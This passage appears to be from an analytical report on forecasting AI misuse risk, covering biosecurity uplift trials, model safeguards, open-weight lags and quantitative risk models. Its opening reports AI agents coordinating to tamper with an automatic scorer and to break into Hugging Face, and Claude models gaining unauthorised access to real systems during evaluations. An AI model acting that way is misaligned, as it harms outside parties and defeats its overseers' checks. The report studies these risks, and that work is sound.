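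METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, independently investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the board over a week and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick or tamper with it. They rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. A forecaster looking for signs of hostility would have found little, but the agents later compromised parts of another company's live systems.

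After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily its models attack systems outside their task. In preliminary experiments, the rate of these attacks could fall to less than 1% of its original level when a model ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI's customers use. If this holds up, rates from capability tests greatly overstate how often the same model would attack outside systems in ordinary use.

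Even if a model misbehaves less often in ordinary use than in tests, it can cause more incidents there because it runs far more often. A model that misbehaves in 10% of 1,000 test runs causes 100 incidents, but if it misbehaves in 0.1% of a million ordinary runs, it causes 1,000. Developers also run many models internally without the protections their customers get, and both of the July incidents happened in settings like that.

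Published incident rates should also count only the runs in which an incident was possible. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during evaluations. The testers had wrongly told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Dividing by all of those transcripts gives a rate of about one in 120 million, but only 9.2 million showed enough signs of internet access for a closer look. A model without internet access can't break into outside systems, whatever its inclinations, so including such runs makes the rate misleadingly low.

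### What would they need?

Getting information is only an early stage of a biological attack. Peppin and colleagues cite a chain that runs from a person's intention to an idea, biological data, a live agent, growth and testing, and then release. They argue that researchers should assess the whole chain, because better advice doesn't by itself provide a laboratory, equipment, materials or hands-on skill.

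Even at the planning stage, RAND's study of 45 people and OpenAI's of 100 found no statistically significant gain for people using a model over people using only the internet. Those results are out of date now that there are newer models, but the argument about the chain doesn't depend on them, because it would apply even to a model that gave perfect advice.

The later stages can keep the overall chance of harm low without cancelling a model's effect on it. Suppose a beginner has a 10% chance of producing a workable plan and, given one, a 2% chance of carrying it out. The overall chance is 0.2%. If a model raises the first figure to 40%, the overall chance rises to 0.8%, which is still small, as Peppin and colleagues would expect, but four times what it was.

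The effect of AI advice on the risk of harm depends on whether any attackers have a laboratory and everything else they need except the knowledge. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) considers this for different kinds of attacker. A lone actor mainly gets information and help with troubleshooting, and still has to do the physical work. An organised group can combine the information with its members' skills and equipment. An insider may already have permission to use the laboratory, so many of the usual checks don't apply. States already have so much ability that AI adds proportionally less, but a small improvement to a large programme could matter more than a big improvement to one with little chance of success.

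Peppin and colleagues cite the estimate of 30,000 people to show how few have the skills and materials. But 30,000 is a large number if only one of them has to try, and materials are not much of a barrier for these people. They also need less help from AI, so they add more to the existing risk than to the risk from a new model.

Companies that sell synthetic DNA are another part of the chain, and many of them screen orders for dangerous sequences. Chan and colleagues call this a critical control point because it is where a design on a computer becomes a physical molecule. They also warn that AI-assisted design is putting more strain on screening and that benchtop machines for making DNA are becoming more common. A forecaster who assumes that current screening will work equally well against future models may therefore underestimate the risk. But suppliers can also improve their screening and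 check customers as well as orders.

Equipment could become less of a barrier for people who can use automated laboratories. Chan and colleagues describe three experiments in which OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote instructions that a laboratory robot followed to assemble DNA correctly. A person would still need access to such a robot, and producing and releasing a dangerous agent takes much more than assembling DNA.

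Materials hardly matter for cyber attacks. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that one long attempt at a practice company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with public weights. Few attackers would find this too expensive. Leaving materials out therefore makes forecasts of biological harm much too high, at least for beginners, but barely changes forecasts of break-ins.

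### One model, several levels of risk

The same model can pose very different risks because its developer can release it with different safeguards for different users. In late 2026, OpenAI gave SecureBio several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra to test before release, some with filters that check conversations for dangerous biology and some without. The model itself can also refuse requests, separately from the filters.

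SecureBio (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, gives refusal rates for requests to help get around the screening of DNA orders.

| Version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| **No biological safeguards** | 0% |
| **Filters off, early version** | 2.1% |
| **Filters off, updated version** | 100% |
| **Full public safeguards** | 100% |

The versions had about the same ability, all scoring between about 59% and 62% on the Virology Capabilities Test questions they answered. A forecaster who knew only those scores could not have told a version that helped with almost every dangerous request from one that helped with none.

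The 2.1% refusal rate was a surprise. Earlier models that SecureBio had tested before release, including GPT-6 Astra, refused every such request even with the filters off, so a forecast based on that record would have been 100%. SecureBio reported the problem on 30 October, and the updated versions it received on 6 November refused every request. Ability scores don't change that fast, and a forecast of refusals made a year ahead would be mostly a guess about the developer's decisions.

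The early version might not have put the public at much greater risk, since the full safeguards blocked every request throughout. The model's own refusals matter when the filters fail or when OpenAI turns them off for trusted users. Refusal rates also don't measure the quality of the model's answers. For some requests it didn't refuse, GPT-6.2 Astra substituted harmless material and kept helping. SecureBio thought this could reduce the direct risk, but that a user might still be able to apply the help to something harmful.

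Without any biological safeguards, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 69.8% on the screening test, compared with 72.8% for GPT-6 Astra. The scores measure how well the models defeated screening software, and don't show that a supplier would have filled an order. But they show that ability, materials and safeguards aren't separate. If the safeguards failed, the model could help someone get past the screening that forecasters might otherwise count on to stop them.

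Testing a model without safeguards overstates what an ordinary user can get from it on the day of release, while testing it with safeguards can understate what a persistent user, a trusted insider or someone who steals the weights could get. Even a model that refuses every request in a fixed test set may still comply with real users, who can keep trying and can ask for things the test didn't include. A prediction about use should therefore state which version of the model it is about and who has access to that version.

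Most of these tests cover general-purpose models, but biologists also use specialised AI tools to analyse or design proteins and genomes. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 such tools in 76 countries. The analysts examined 57 of the most advanced in detail, and 82.5% had at least one openly available part. Of the tools they considered potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open. They found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how easily people could get it.

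Under *managed access*, a developer would give the riskier tools only to users it has vetted, and could withdraw a tool later. Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. The developers of Evo 2, a model that analyses and generates DNA sequences, left out data on viruses that infect humans. Other researchers later recovered a modest amount of the missing ability, so leaving out the data isn't enough if people can modify the model.

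These tools probably matter most for predictions about trained teams, who know what to use them for and how to test the results. Chan and colleagues add that no published study has shown AI designing a new human pathogen that researchers then made and confirmed. An uplift trial that gives experts only a chatbot may still not measure everything a well-equipped team could do.

### How long do safeguards delay misuse?

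The developer of an *open-weight* model, whose weights are public, can't monitor users, close accounts or withdraw the model, and users can remove its safeguards. If open-weight models reach the same ability as closed ones a few months later, the safeguards on closed models mostly delay misuse.

In July 2026, UK AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber ability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months in October. Epoch AI found an average lag of about four months in general ability since January 2026.

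The size of the lag depends on the test. On AISI's short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as models released four months earlier. On the practice networks, it was comparable to a model almost seven months older. AISI considers the second comparison weaker because it used fewer tests. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

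GPT-6 Astra came out around the start of September 2026. If the cyber lag stays at six to seven months, an open-weight model should match it in March or April 2027. This forecast is useful but rough, and it depends on open-weight developers reproducing some very large recent gains. AISI warned that its comparison can't show whether they will, because it mostly covers models from before those gains.

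Once an open-weight model catches up with the frontier on capability, it may have almost no safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports on a test by SaferAI, a nonprofit, in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the cyber-offense or risky biology tasks. Epoch AI reports that a later model, GLM-5.3, built working exploits for six releases of Firefox at roughly $1,000 each.

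Forecasters should therefore give safeguards more weight in short-term predictions than in long-term ones. Safeguards could prevent most people from using the best model's most dangerous abilities for the next three months. Within two years, though, somebody will probably have released an equally capable open-weight model, so testing a model without safeguards may be a better guide to what people will be able to use. The delay is still valuable if defenders use it to fix their systems. Open-weight models can also help defenders, as they helped Hugging Face's security team reconstruct the July break-in.

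### What determined people have that testers don't

Some omissions make tests underestimate a threat. A tester usually gives one model, or one person, a fixed amount of time. A determined attacker can take months, bring in other people, and use one model to check another's work. A test result also covers only the models tested, while an attacker can switch to better ones as they come out. A project that starts with a model from 2026 might finish with one from 2027.

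Agents can do more by working together, as the message board at OpenAI shows. More than 50 agents had posted on it within a few hours of the first message, and they quickly found a general way to cheat on the evaluation. Later, one agent found a way to get data out of Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of others were using it within hours. The agents were running in separate test environments, and OpenAI hadn't intended them to cooperate.

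Suppose each agent independently has a 1% chance of making a useful discovery. The chance that at least one succeeds is 39% with 50 agents and 99% with 500. If the agents share what they find, one success gives all of them the discovery. A test that ran each agent separately and averaged the results would give a score of 1%, which is correct for one agent but far too low for the group.

Larger groups also have disadvantages. Several days before the break-in, the agents' activity overloaded one of OpenAI's internal services and triggered an alarm, although OpenAI didn't recognise how serious the problem was. Human groups have to recruit and pay people, and every extra member could go to the police. Spending longer on a biological attack also means placing more orders and giving suppliers and colleagues more chances to notice. The tests leave out these disadvantages along with the advantages,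 so a forecast that gives an attacker more time and help should also give defenders more chances to stop the attack.

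## Can the missing steps be modelled well enough to predict harm?

Risk modellers put the missing factors back by estimating each one and multiplying them. For attacks carried out by people, the simplest version is:

expected events per year = capable actors × yearly chance that each one attempts an attack × chance of success × chance of not being stopped

"Capable" here means having the equipment, materials and time to try, and "success" means finishing the job if nobody intervenes. If people in a trial succeed 1% of the time without an AI model and 2% with it, the modeller accounts for this uplift by raising the chance of success from 1% to 2%, which doubles the expected number of events. This works only if the volunteers resemble the actors in the equation and the trial covers the whole task.

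AI can change the other factors too, so modellers must avoid counting the same gain twice. They would do this if, for instance, they added newly skilled people to the number of capable actors and then raised everyone's chance of success because of the same skills. Chan and colleagues recommend modelling uplift explicitly for different kinds of actor, which in practice means working out the equation for each kind and adding the results.

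### A doubling inside a hundredfold range

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 1,000 capable actors. Each has a 0.1% chance of attempting an attack in a given year, attempts succeed 1% of the time, and nobody is ever stopped, so the last factor is 1:

1,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 events a year

A rate of 0.01 events a year is one event a century. If a new model doubles the chance of success, the rate rises to 0.02, or one event every fifty years.

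Suppose a trial measured the doubling perfectly, but the attempt rate is a guess between 0.01% and 1%. The forecast is then 0.001 to 0.1 events a year without the new model and 0.002 to 0.2 with it. These ranges overlap almost completely because the guess about the attempt rate can change the forecast by a factor of 100, while the new model changes it by a factor of 2.

The trial is still useful because the model doubles the expected number of events at any attempt rate, as long as it doesn't also change that rate. A modeller could therefore be quite confident that a model doubles a risk and have almost no idea how large the risk is. Developers need both numbers, because preventing the extra events is worth a hundred times as much at the top of the range as at the bottom.

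### Three hundred quiet years

Ten years of observation would barely distinguish a rate of 0.01 attacks a year from a rate of 0.02. If attacks happen independently and at a steady rate, the chance of seeing none in a given period is e^(−rate × years), which over ten years is 90% at the lower rate and 82% at the higher. A decade without an attack would therefore favour the lower rate by only 1.1 to 1, and it would take about 300 years without one to favour it by 20 to 1. Exactly one attack in ten years would favour the higher rate by less than 2 to 1.

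Very high forecasts are easier to test. At 0.2 events a year, the top of the range in the example, the chance of a decade with no events is only 14%. Such a decade would therefore be evidence against the highest forecasts, but it would do little to distinguish between the lower ones.

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) cites a similar warning from JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government. Righetti also cites a 2005 survey for US Senator Richard Lugar, in which experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%. Insurgents in Iraq set off bombs containing chlorine in 2006 and 2007, so whether the forecast attack happened depends on how it is defined. Even with a perfect definition, a single 50% forecast would have been consistent with either outcome.

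For cyberattacks, the obstacle is incomplete records rather than a shortage of events.

### When a forecast prevents what it predicts

Suppose forecasters announce a 20% chance of a serious biological attack within ten years. The government responds by requiring DNA suppliers to screen their orders, and no attack follows. The forecast may have been right at the time, and may even have prevented the attack, but it will look like a false alarm. Conversely, a reassuring forecast can lead a government to drop its precautions, which makes an attack more likely.

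Conditional forecasts partly avoid this problem. The forecasters could have said 20% if suppliers don't have to screen and 5% if they do. If the law then passed, the 20% forecast would go unscored instead of looking wrong. But nobody would find out whether 20% was right, so nobody could check the gap between the two forecasts, which was the reason for passing the law.

The condition in a forecast can also be evidence about the risk. A forecaster who believes screening helps could still sensibly give a higher risk for the world with screening, because a government is more likely to require it after a near miss. To estimate the law's effect, we have to ask about a government that passes it for reasons unrelated to the risk.

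In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts estimated how severe the harm from various AI risks would be over five years, under two scenarios. In one, organisations and governments make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to address the risks. Specifying the response keeps the experts from mixing their views of the danger with their guesses about what people will do about it. But even someone who knew everything that had happened might struggle to say whether the efforts counted as pragmatic.

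### Who would carry out a biological attack?

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, modelled the path from intent to a biological event as a chain of independent steps. An actor's chance of passing each step rises with the actor's power along an S-shaped curve. In the model, a few actors have a great deal of power and most have little. Sandberg and Nelson assumed the shapes of both the curve and the power distribution, so their results follow from those assumptions and aren't estimates of the actual risk.

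Sandberg and Nelson found that if an event occurred, a powerful actor would probably be behind it, even though weak actors are far more numerous. With fewer steps, weak actors quickly become the more likely source. As a simpler example, suppose that 10,000 weak actors pass each step 10% of the time, that 10 strong actors pass each step 90% of the time, and that they all try. With six steps, we would expect 0.01 successes from the weak actors and 5.3 from the strong ones. With three steps, we would expect 10 from the weak actors and 7.3 from the strong ones.

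Helping weak actors with every step can have the same effect as removing steps. Tripling their chance of passing each of the six steps, from 10% to 30%, raises their expected successes 729-fold, from 0.01 to 7.3, which is more than the strong actors achieve. If AI triples their chance on only two of the six steps, the increase is ninefold and the strong actors stay far ahead. To judge which actors to worry about, a forecaster therefore needs to know how many of the difficult steps a model helps with, which can't be worked out from average uplift.

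### From a laboratory trial to deaths per year

Righetti's model, published by the research organisation GovAI, comes closest to filling in the whole equation. It covers one kind of attack, in which up to five people, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, make a virus and start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. Righetti estimates the current risk, then the risk if AI has crossed two thresholds. The first is met if a randomised trial shows that AI enables an additional 10% of science and technology graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and the second if an expert panel judges that AI can help produce satisfactory attack plans.

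The table gives the inputs that change, with the estimate before and after AI crosses the thresholds.

| Input | Laboratory biology PhDs | Science and technology graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Number of people** | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| **Share who could make the virus** | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| **Yearly attempts per million able people** | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

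Three more inputs are how many people the authorities or other obstacles would stop, the chance that an attack causes an epidemic (about 20%), and the number of deaths if it does (about 2.5 million).

As a result, the yearly chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Righetti values the extra 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion.

The head counts are the inputs closest to measurements. Righetti judged the rest from case studies, comparisons with other fields, a forecasting survey and interviews. A trial could measure the elevenfold rise in graduates' ability, but not the doubling of their attempt rate. The nearest equivalent to such a trial, at Active Site, found no gain in completed workflows. Multiplying the two increases gives a 22-fold rise in attempts by able graduates. If Righetti had assumed that AI makes people more able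 but no more willing, the rise would be elevenfold.

The 90% ranges run from 0.02% to 1.4% a year before AI crosses the thresholds and from 0.15% to 13% afterwards, so the bottom of the second range equals the central estimate for the first. As in the invented example, the estimated effect of AI (about sevenfold) is much smaller than the uncertainty about the starting point (seventyfold).

Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the analysis and gave their own estimates. The experts' median was 0.1% and the superforecasters' was 0.6%, both close to Righetti's. This is some reassurance that the judgements aren't unusual, but the reviewers may have anchored on Righetti's numbers.

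### What experts thought a test score would mean

Another approach is to skip the separate factors and ask people for the final probability. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, July 2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters for the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They also estimated how that chance would change under 13 scenarios about what AI could do, and under various safeguards.

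| Condition | Median expert's yearly risk |
|---|---|
| **None** | 0.3% |
| **AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test** | 1.5% |
| **AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus** | 1.25% |
| **The same, but with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening by DNA suppliers** | 0.4% |

Most survey participants didn't expect AI to match the top virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did so in April 2025, within months of the survey. This was the only part of the forecast that anyone could check, and most of the experts were wrong about it by at least five years.

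This also undermines the 0.3%. A forecaster's overall risk estimate has to be an average of their estimates if the condition is met and if it isn't, weighted by how likely they think each case is. Someone who gave 0.3% overall and 1.5% if the condition is met can't have thought the condition more than 20% likely, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. Group medians don't have to follow this rule exactly, but they should be close. Since the condition has been met, 1.5% could be read as the experts' current forecast.

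The 1.5% estimate may not apply to a world with o3. People who thought this score was years away probably imagined that an AI capable of it would be far more capable in other ways too. If so, their estimate was for a world with much better AI in general. The median for half of non-experts being able to make influenza was slightly lower, at 1.25%, although that would be much more direct evidence of danger than any written test. The difference between the two medians could be noise, but the experts evidently didn't treat the test score as weak evidence.

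The experts' estimate for safeguards may hold up better because it doesn't depend on when AI reaches a particular score. They thought that two measures together would remove most of the added risk. But nobody can check this unless one of the scenarios they compared happens and lasts for a very long time.

### What a real trial did to the forecasts

A survey that accompanied the Active Site trial later let the institute see how people responded to real evidence. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes how the 77 participants forecast the trial's results and also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage.

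The virologists knew the most about the work but made the least accurate predictions. Their median forecast was that 40% of novices with AI models would complete the core tasks, compared with 16% for superforecasters and an actual figure of 5.2%. The groups were small, so the ranking is uncertain, but the result weakens the case for models that depend on specialists' estimates of success rates.

The median outbreak forecast was again 0.3%, and the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Three months later, 65 participants returned and learned the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their outbreak forecasts, 30 left them unchanged and 9 raised them. The median fell by a third, from 0.3% to 0.2%, which is a tiny change compared with the 200-fold range in the original forecasts.

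The range of answers became much narrower, but participants had also seen one another's forecasts by then, and forecasts can converge without becoming more accurate.

Parry and colleagues also asked participants about a future trial in which 25% of novices succeed with AI and 5% without. For this fivefold uplift, the median outbreak forecast was 0.7%, a little over twice the 0.3% participants gave in the original survey. Under the equation, this could be reasonable. If novices accounted for a third of the total risk and their part grew fivefold, the total would grow by a factor of 2.3. The other two thirds would come from laboratory accidents, which the question included, and from people who don't need the help. Participants may have had other reasons, such as the stages the trial leaves out, but either way a ratio from a trial doesn't carry over directly to the total risk.

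### Turning hacking scores into dollars

In cyber, modellers have more data on past attacks and many benchmarks to choose from. But *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), a pilot study by SaferAI, points out that no cybersecurity benchmark connects particular scores to concrete threats, such as whether a model could carry out a ransomware attack by itself. SaferAI asked experts to make that connection for one benchmark and one factor in a risk model.

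*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by leading states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each necessary step.

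The researchers first estimated every factor for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help, using reports of past attacks and experts' corrections. They then chose tasks of increasing difficulty from two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench tests models on real flaws from programs that pay people to report them. For each factor and each task, experts imagined a model that could solve that task and all the easier ones, and estimated the factor's new value. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range. They then discussed their answers and made the estimates again.

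Finally, a computer drew values from one expert's ranges, multiplied them, and repeated this many times with different experts. This produced a spread of possible yearly losses.

One ransomware model needed 50 estimates from each expert in each round. Nine of the 43 experts the researchers approached agreed to take part, and they covered only that model. For the other eight risk models, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts. Both groups gave estimates for the ransomware model, and the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. But their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower, and their estimates of the added risk could be more than ten times lower.

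Murray and colleagues found that the AI of late 2025 increased the risk in seven of the nine models. The two exceptions, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, are probably due in part to the method. The researchers noticed that simulated experts narrowed skewed ranges, which can lower the average. For example, if most attacks of some kind cost $1 million but one in ten costs $20 million, the average is $2.9 million. A simulated expert who thinks AI makes attacks worse might answer "about $1.5 million, give or take a little". That answer raises the typical loss but lowers the average by nearly half, because it leaves out the rare $20 million attacks.

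The benchmark scores in these models are measured, and the figures for past attacks rest partly on incomplete records, but every step connecting a score to an attack is based on judgement. The models also assume that attackers have full access to the AI and that defenders don't respond to it. Murray and colleagues say the results aren't forecasts and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

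### A conclusion that survives bad inputs

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) built on this work to look for a minimum threshold that every developer could share. They calculated the added harm by multiplying the number of attacks, the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtracting the harm that would have occurred without AI. They estimate that giving the public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year in cyber harm.

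This figure starts from a published estimate of global cybercrime losses, $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The main measure of AI ability is how often models completed The Last Ones, AISI's undefended practice network. The authors chose the remaining values themselves, including how much AI adds to each kind of attack and how much different forms of access reduce the harm. They also set AI's help to defenders at zero, although nearly three quarters of the total comes from phishing, common malware and similar crimes, where they think defenders already use AI most.

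Anterola and colleagues therefore make only one strong claim from the dollar figures, that public access adds more than $1 billion a year in harm. The $1 billion figure comes from a California law, where it refers to a single incident, so it is only a rough yardstick. If global losses are $100 billion, the added harm is still about $14 billion. If defenders cancelled out all the added phishing and common malware, about $18 billion would remain.

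This is a sensible way to use a poor estimate, because an error of a factor of ten would not change the answer to a yes-or-no question when the threshold is 68 times lower. But the claim is less secure than these checks suggest, because they test the starting figure and one kind of defence while leaving most of the other guesses fixed. If AI also helps defenders against sophisticated attacks, the net harm could be zero or negative.

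The analysis began with expected harm, but the proposed threshold is a test score that outsiders can check, and it doesn't depend on the dollar figures. A model would need stronger safeguards once its success rate on The Last Ones was reliably above zero, with the testing software and token budget fixed in advance.

The biology analysis uses the same structure but gives no values for the number of attempts or the harm per attack, because the evidence was judged too thin for a threshold. It does correct the common mistake of multiplying the chances of success for steps that an attacker can get around. If there are several ways past an obstacle, a modeller who considers only one will underestimate the risk.

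### The case for modelling anyway

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 22 experts. Jackson, Raman and colleagues, who include developers of two of the main methods, acknowledge that no AI-enabled catastrophe has occurred to check the models against, and that waiting for one would defeat the purpose. They still think models are worth building, partly because modellers have to write down assumptions that people otherwise leave unstated.

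Someone who thinks the risk is exaggerated can take one of Righetti's attempt rates, 0.06 per million, and explain why it should be lower. It is much harder to argue with a claim like "meaningful uplift could enable a lone actor". But writing down the inputs won't necessarily produce agreement. Righetti notes that two researchers who used similar models of nuclear terrorism reached vastly different conclusions.

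Models can also show which uncertainties matter most. In the invented example, a better trial would hardly narrow the forecast, while reducing the uncertainty about the attempt rate from a hundredfold to tenfold would narrow it by a factor of ten. The ranking is less helpful when the factors contribute about equally to the uncertainty, as Murray and colleagues found for all four of theirs. And knowing that the attempt rate matters most doesn't provide a way to measure it.

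Models may be more reliable for comparing safeguards than for estimating total harm. Jackson and colleagues note that two models could disagree about yearly damage but still rank three safeguards in the same order, which may be all a decision-maker needs. Such agreement is reassuring only if the models are independent, and many of the models discussed here are not. Anterola and colleagues took their method from SaferAI. Righetti is also an author of the Forecasting Research Institute's study, so the similar baseline risks in that study and Righetti's other work are weaker evidence than two independent findings would be.

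### False precision

The main objection is that a calculation makes guesses look like measurements. A more detailed model needs more inputs, and someone has to guess each one. Participants in the workshop worried that more detailed models could give a "false sense of accuracy" when the data are poor.

Uncertainty ranges meant to guard against this can be far too narrow. Suppose each of the equation's four factors could be three times too high or three times too low. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the answer is uncertain by a factor of about 9 in each direction. If they all go the same way, the factor is 81. Jackson and colleagues report that most current models assume independence, although an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Estimating the links between inputs would take a lot of work, since five inputs have 10 pairs and ten inputs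 have 45.

*Bayesian networks*, which represent how the probability of each event depends on others, can include some of these links. SaferAI's models use a simple version. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes larger networks that include defences and give the probability of crossing a risk threshold. But an event that depends on ten yes-or-no conditions can need 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination. Standard networks also can't contain loops, so they can't easily represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other.

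Even a wide and honest range covers only the attacks that somebody thought to model. Jackson and colleagues suggest that many of these models work best as lower bounds on the total risk, which makes them poor evidence that a system is safe. But a model that ignores defenders can overestimate the risk from the attacks it includes, so its total isn't reliably a lower or an upper bound.

Some of the data will also get worse as attackers come to use AI routinely. Modellers will have fewer recent attacks without AI to use as a baseline, so they will have to compare new attacks with older and older ones. Trials can still compare people with and without an AI model, but only on tasks that researchers can safely and legally ask volunteers to do.

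For now, these models are more useful for choosing between safeguards and deciding what to measure next than for predicting how much harm will occur. A developer could reasonably act on Righetti's estimate that AI would make one kind of attack about seven times as likely, if it accepted the judgements behind that estimate. But nobody has measured the 1.0% figure, and the next ten years probably won't show whether it was right.

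## Would narrower targets predict better?

When nobody can check a forecast of harm within a useful time, a forecaster can predict something narrower. Forecasters could check "Trained biologists using the next model will average fewer than three critical failures per written plan" within months of the model's release, but the result might reveal little about harm. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models, explicitly chooses a narrower target. It defines a dangerous capability as a model's ability to advance an adversary along a path to misuse, and leaves out actual harm because that also depends on the user's intent, the setting and any filters.

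### Bandwidth and fidelity

Psychologists call this problem the *bandwidth-fidelity trade-off*. Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser described it in 1957, borrowing the terms from information theory. Bandwidth is how much a test covers, and fidelity is how accurately it measures each thing. An employer with an hour to test each applicant could ask sixty questions about one ability or fifteen about each of four. If a single question has a reliability of 0.05, the sixty-question test has a reliability of 0.76, while each fifteen-question test has a reliability of 0.44.

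The narrow test is more accurate here only because the total number of questions is fixed. In practice, broad scores are often more reliable. *Advancing the Selection of Neurodevelopmental Measures in Epidemiological Studies* points out that a score like IQ combines many tasks, so an error on any one task matters less.

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether broad or narrow tests predict better. *Bandwidth-fidelity dilemma in personality measurement for personnel selection* (Ones and Viswesvaran, 1996) reviews evidence that broad personality measures may predict overall job performance better than narrow ones. *The Impact of Personality in the Selection of Teacher Students* reports that others prefer to choose the narrow traits that matter for a particular job.

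Both sides could be right about different outcomes. Suppose an outcome is the sum of four unrelated, equally important parts. The table compares a perfect test of one part with a test of all four that has a reliability of only 0.5.

| | Correlation with that one part | Correlation with the whole outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Perfect test of one part** | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| **Rough test of all four parts** | 0.35 | 0.71 |

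*The Search for Personality–Intelligence Relations* (Ackerman, 2018) describes the general principle of *Brunswik symmetry*, which is that correlations are highest when the test and the outcome match in both breadth and content. Average correlations between personality traits and mental abilities rarely exceed 0.20. But the tendency to seek out intellectual activity often correlates above 0.40 with tests of acquired knowledge, which is the kind of ability it should affect.

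The evidence for matching is mixed, though. Wee (2018), in *Aligning Predictor-Criterion Bandwidths*, compared students' scores on three ability tests with their grades in maths, German, English and sports. General ability correlated at 0.66 with general academic performance. Once Wee controlled for that relationship, none of the specific abilities predicted performance in any specific subject. In a different analysis of the same data, verbal reasoning accounted for most of the predictive power for every grade, which doesn't support matching either. *The Relation of Personality and Intelligence* found matching useful for only some traits.

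AI models may be more like Wee's students than like the table, because their abilities tend to rise together. If the four parts correlated with one another at 0.75, a perfect test of one part would correlate at 0.90 with the whole. Testing only one part would then lose little, but the test would mostly measure general ability.

An attack fails if any necessary step fails, so the value of a narrow test depends on whether it measures the step that stops attackers. A test of the hardest step could be more useful than a broad average, but a test of a step that everyone can already do would be nearly worthless.

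### Separate results for stages and actors

Chan and colleagues recommend measuring uplift separately for finding information, planning experiments, troubleshooting, doing the physical work, and recovering from failure. They also want separate results for users with different levels of expertise, and warn against directly comparing uplift in written tests with uplift in laboratory trials.

A forecaster could then predict, for example, that a model will raise trained biologists' troubleshooting scores by ten points but leave beginners' laboratory work unchanged. A trial could prove either part wrong. People could no longer defend a single claim of *biological uplift* by citing whichever result suits them.

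The drawback is that each result needs its own evidence. Five stages and four kinds of actor make 20 combinations. If the 153 people in the Active Site trial had been spread evenly across them, each combination would have had fewer than eight people, counting both those with AI and those without. At the usual 5% false-alarm rate, 20 comparisons would also have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm, if they were independent. Researchers can't recruit some of the actors, such as a hostile state's weapons scientists.

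Researchers have measured the physical work stage least. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a small pilot with people who had never worked in such a lab, notes that most earlier studies had tested only whether AI helps people write plans or procedures. Even good results for all five stages wouldn't show that one person could complete them in sequence, just as separate tests of replication missed the handovers between agents.

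### Standard uplift trials

Another proposal is to standardize uplift trials. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes testing at least three conditions: people with ordinary tools such as web search, the AI alone, and people with the AI. Testing the AI alone shows whether the person contributes anything or just passes on the model's answer. The prediction target is the ratio of people's performance with AI to their performance without it.

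Past trials show why common rules would help. The paper's review lists a ratio of 2.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, taken from the model's system card, in a trial where people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. The model's ratio was 1.5 in a later Anthropic trial with the same kind of task, and 1.32 in a trial with a different virology task. A prediction of "at least 1.8" would have been right in the first trial and wrong in the other two. Anterola and colleagues consider expert uplift trials the most relevant evidence in biology, but say only Anthropic runs them and nobody else can replicate them.

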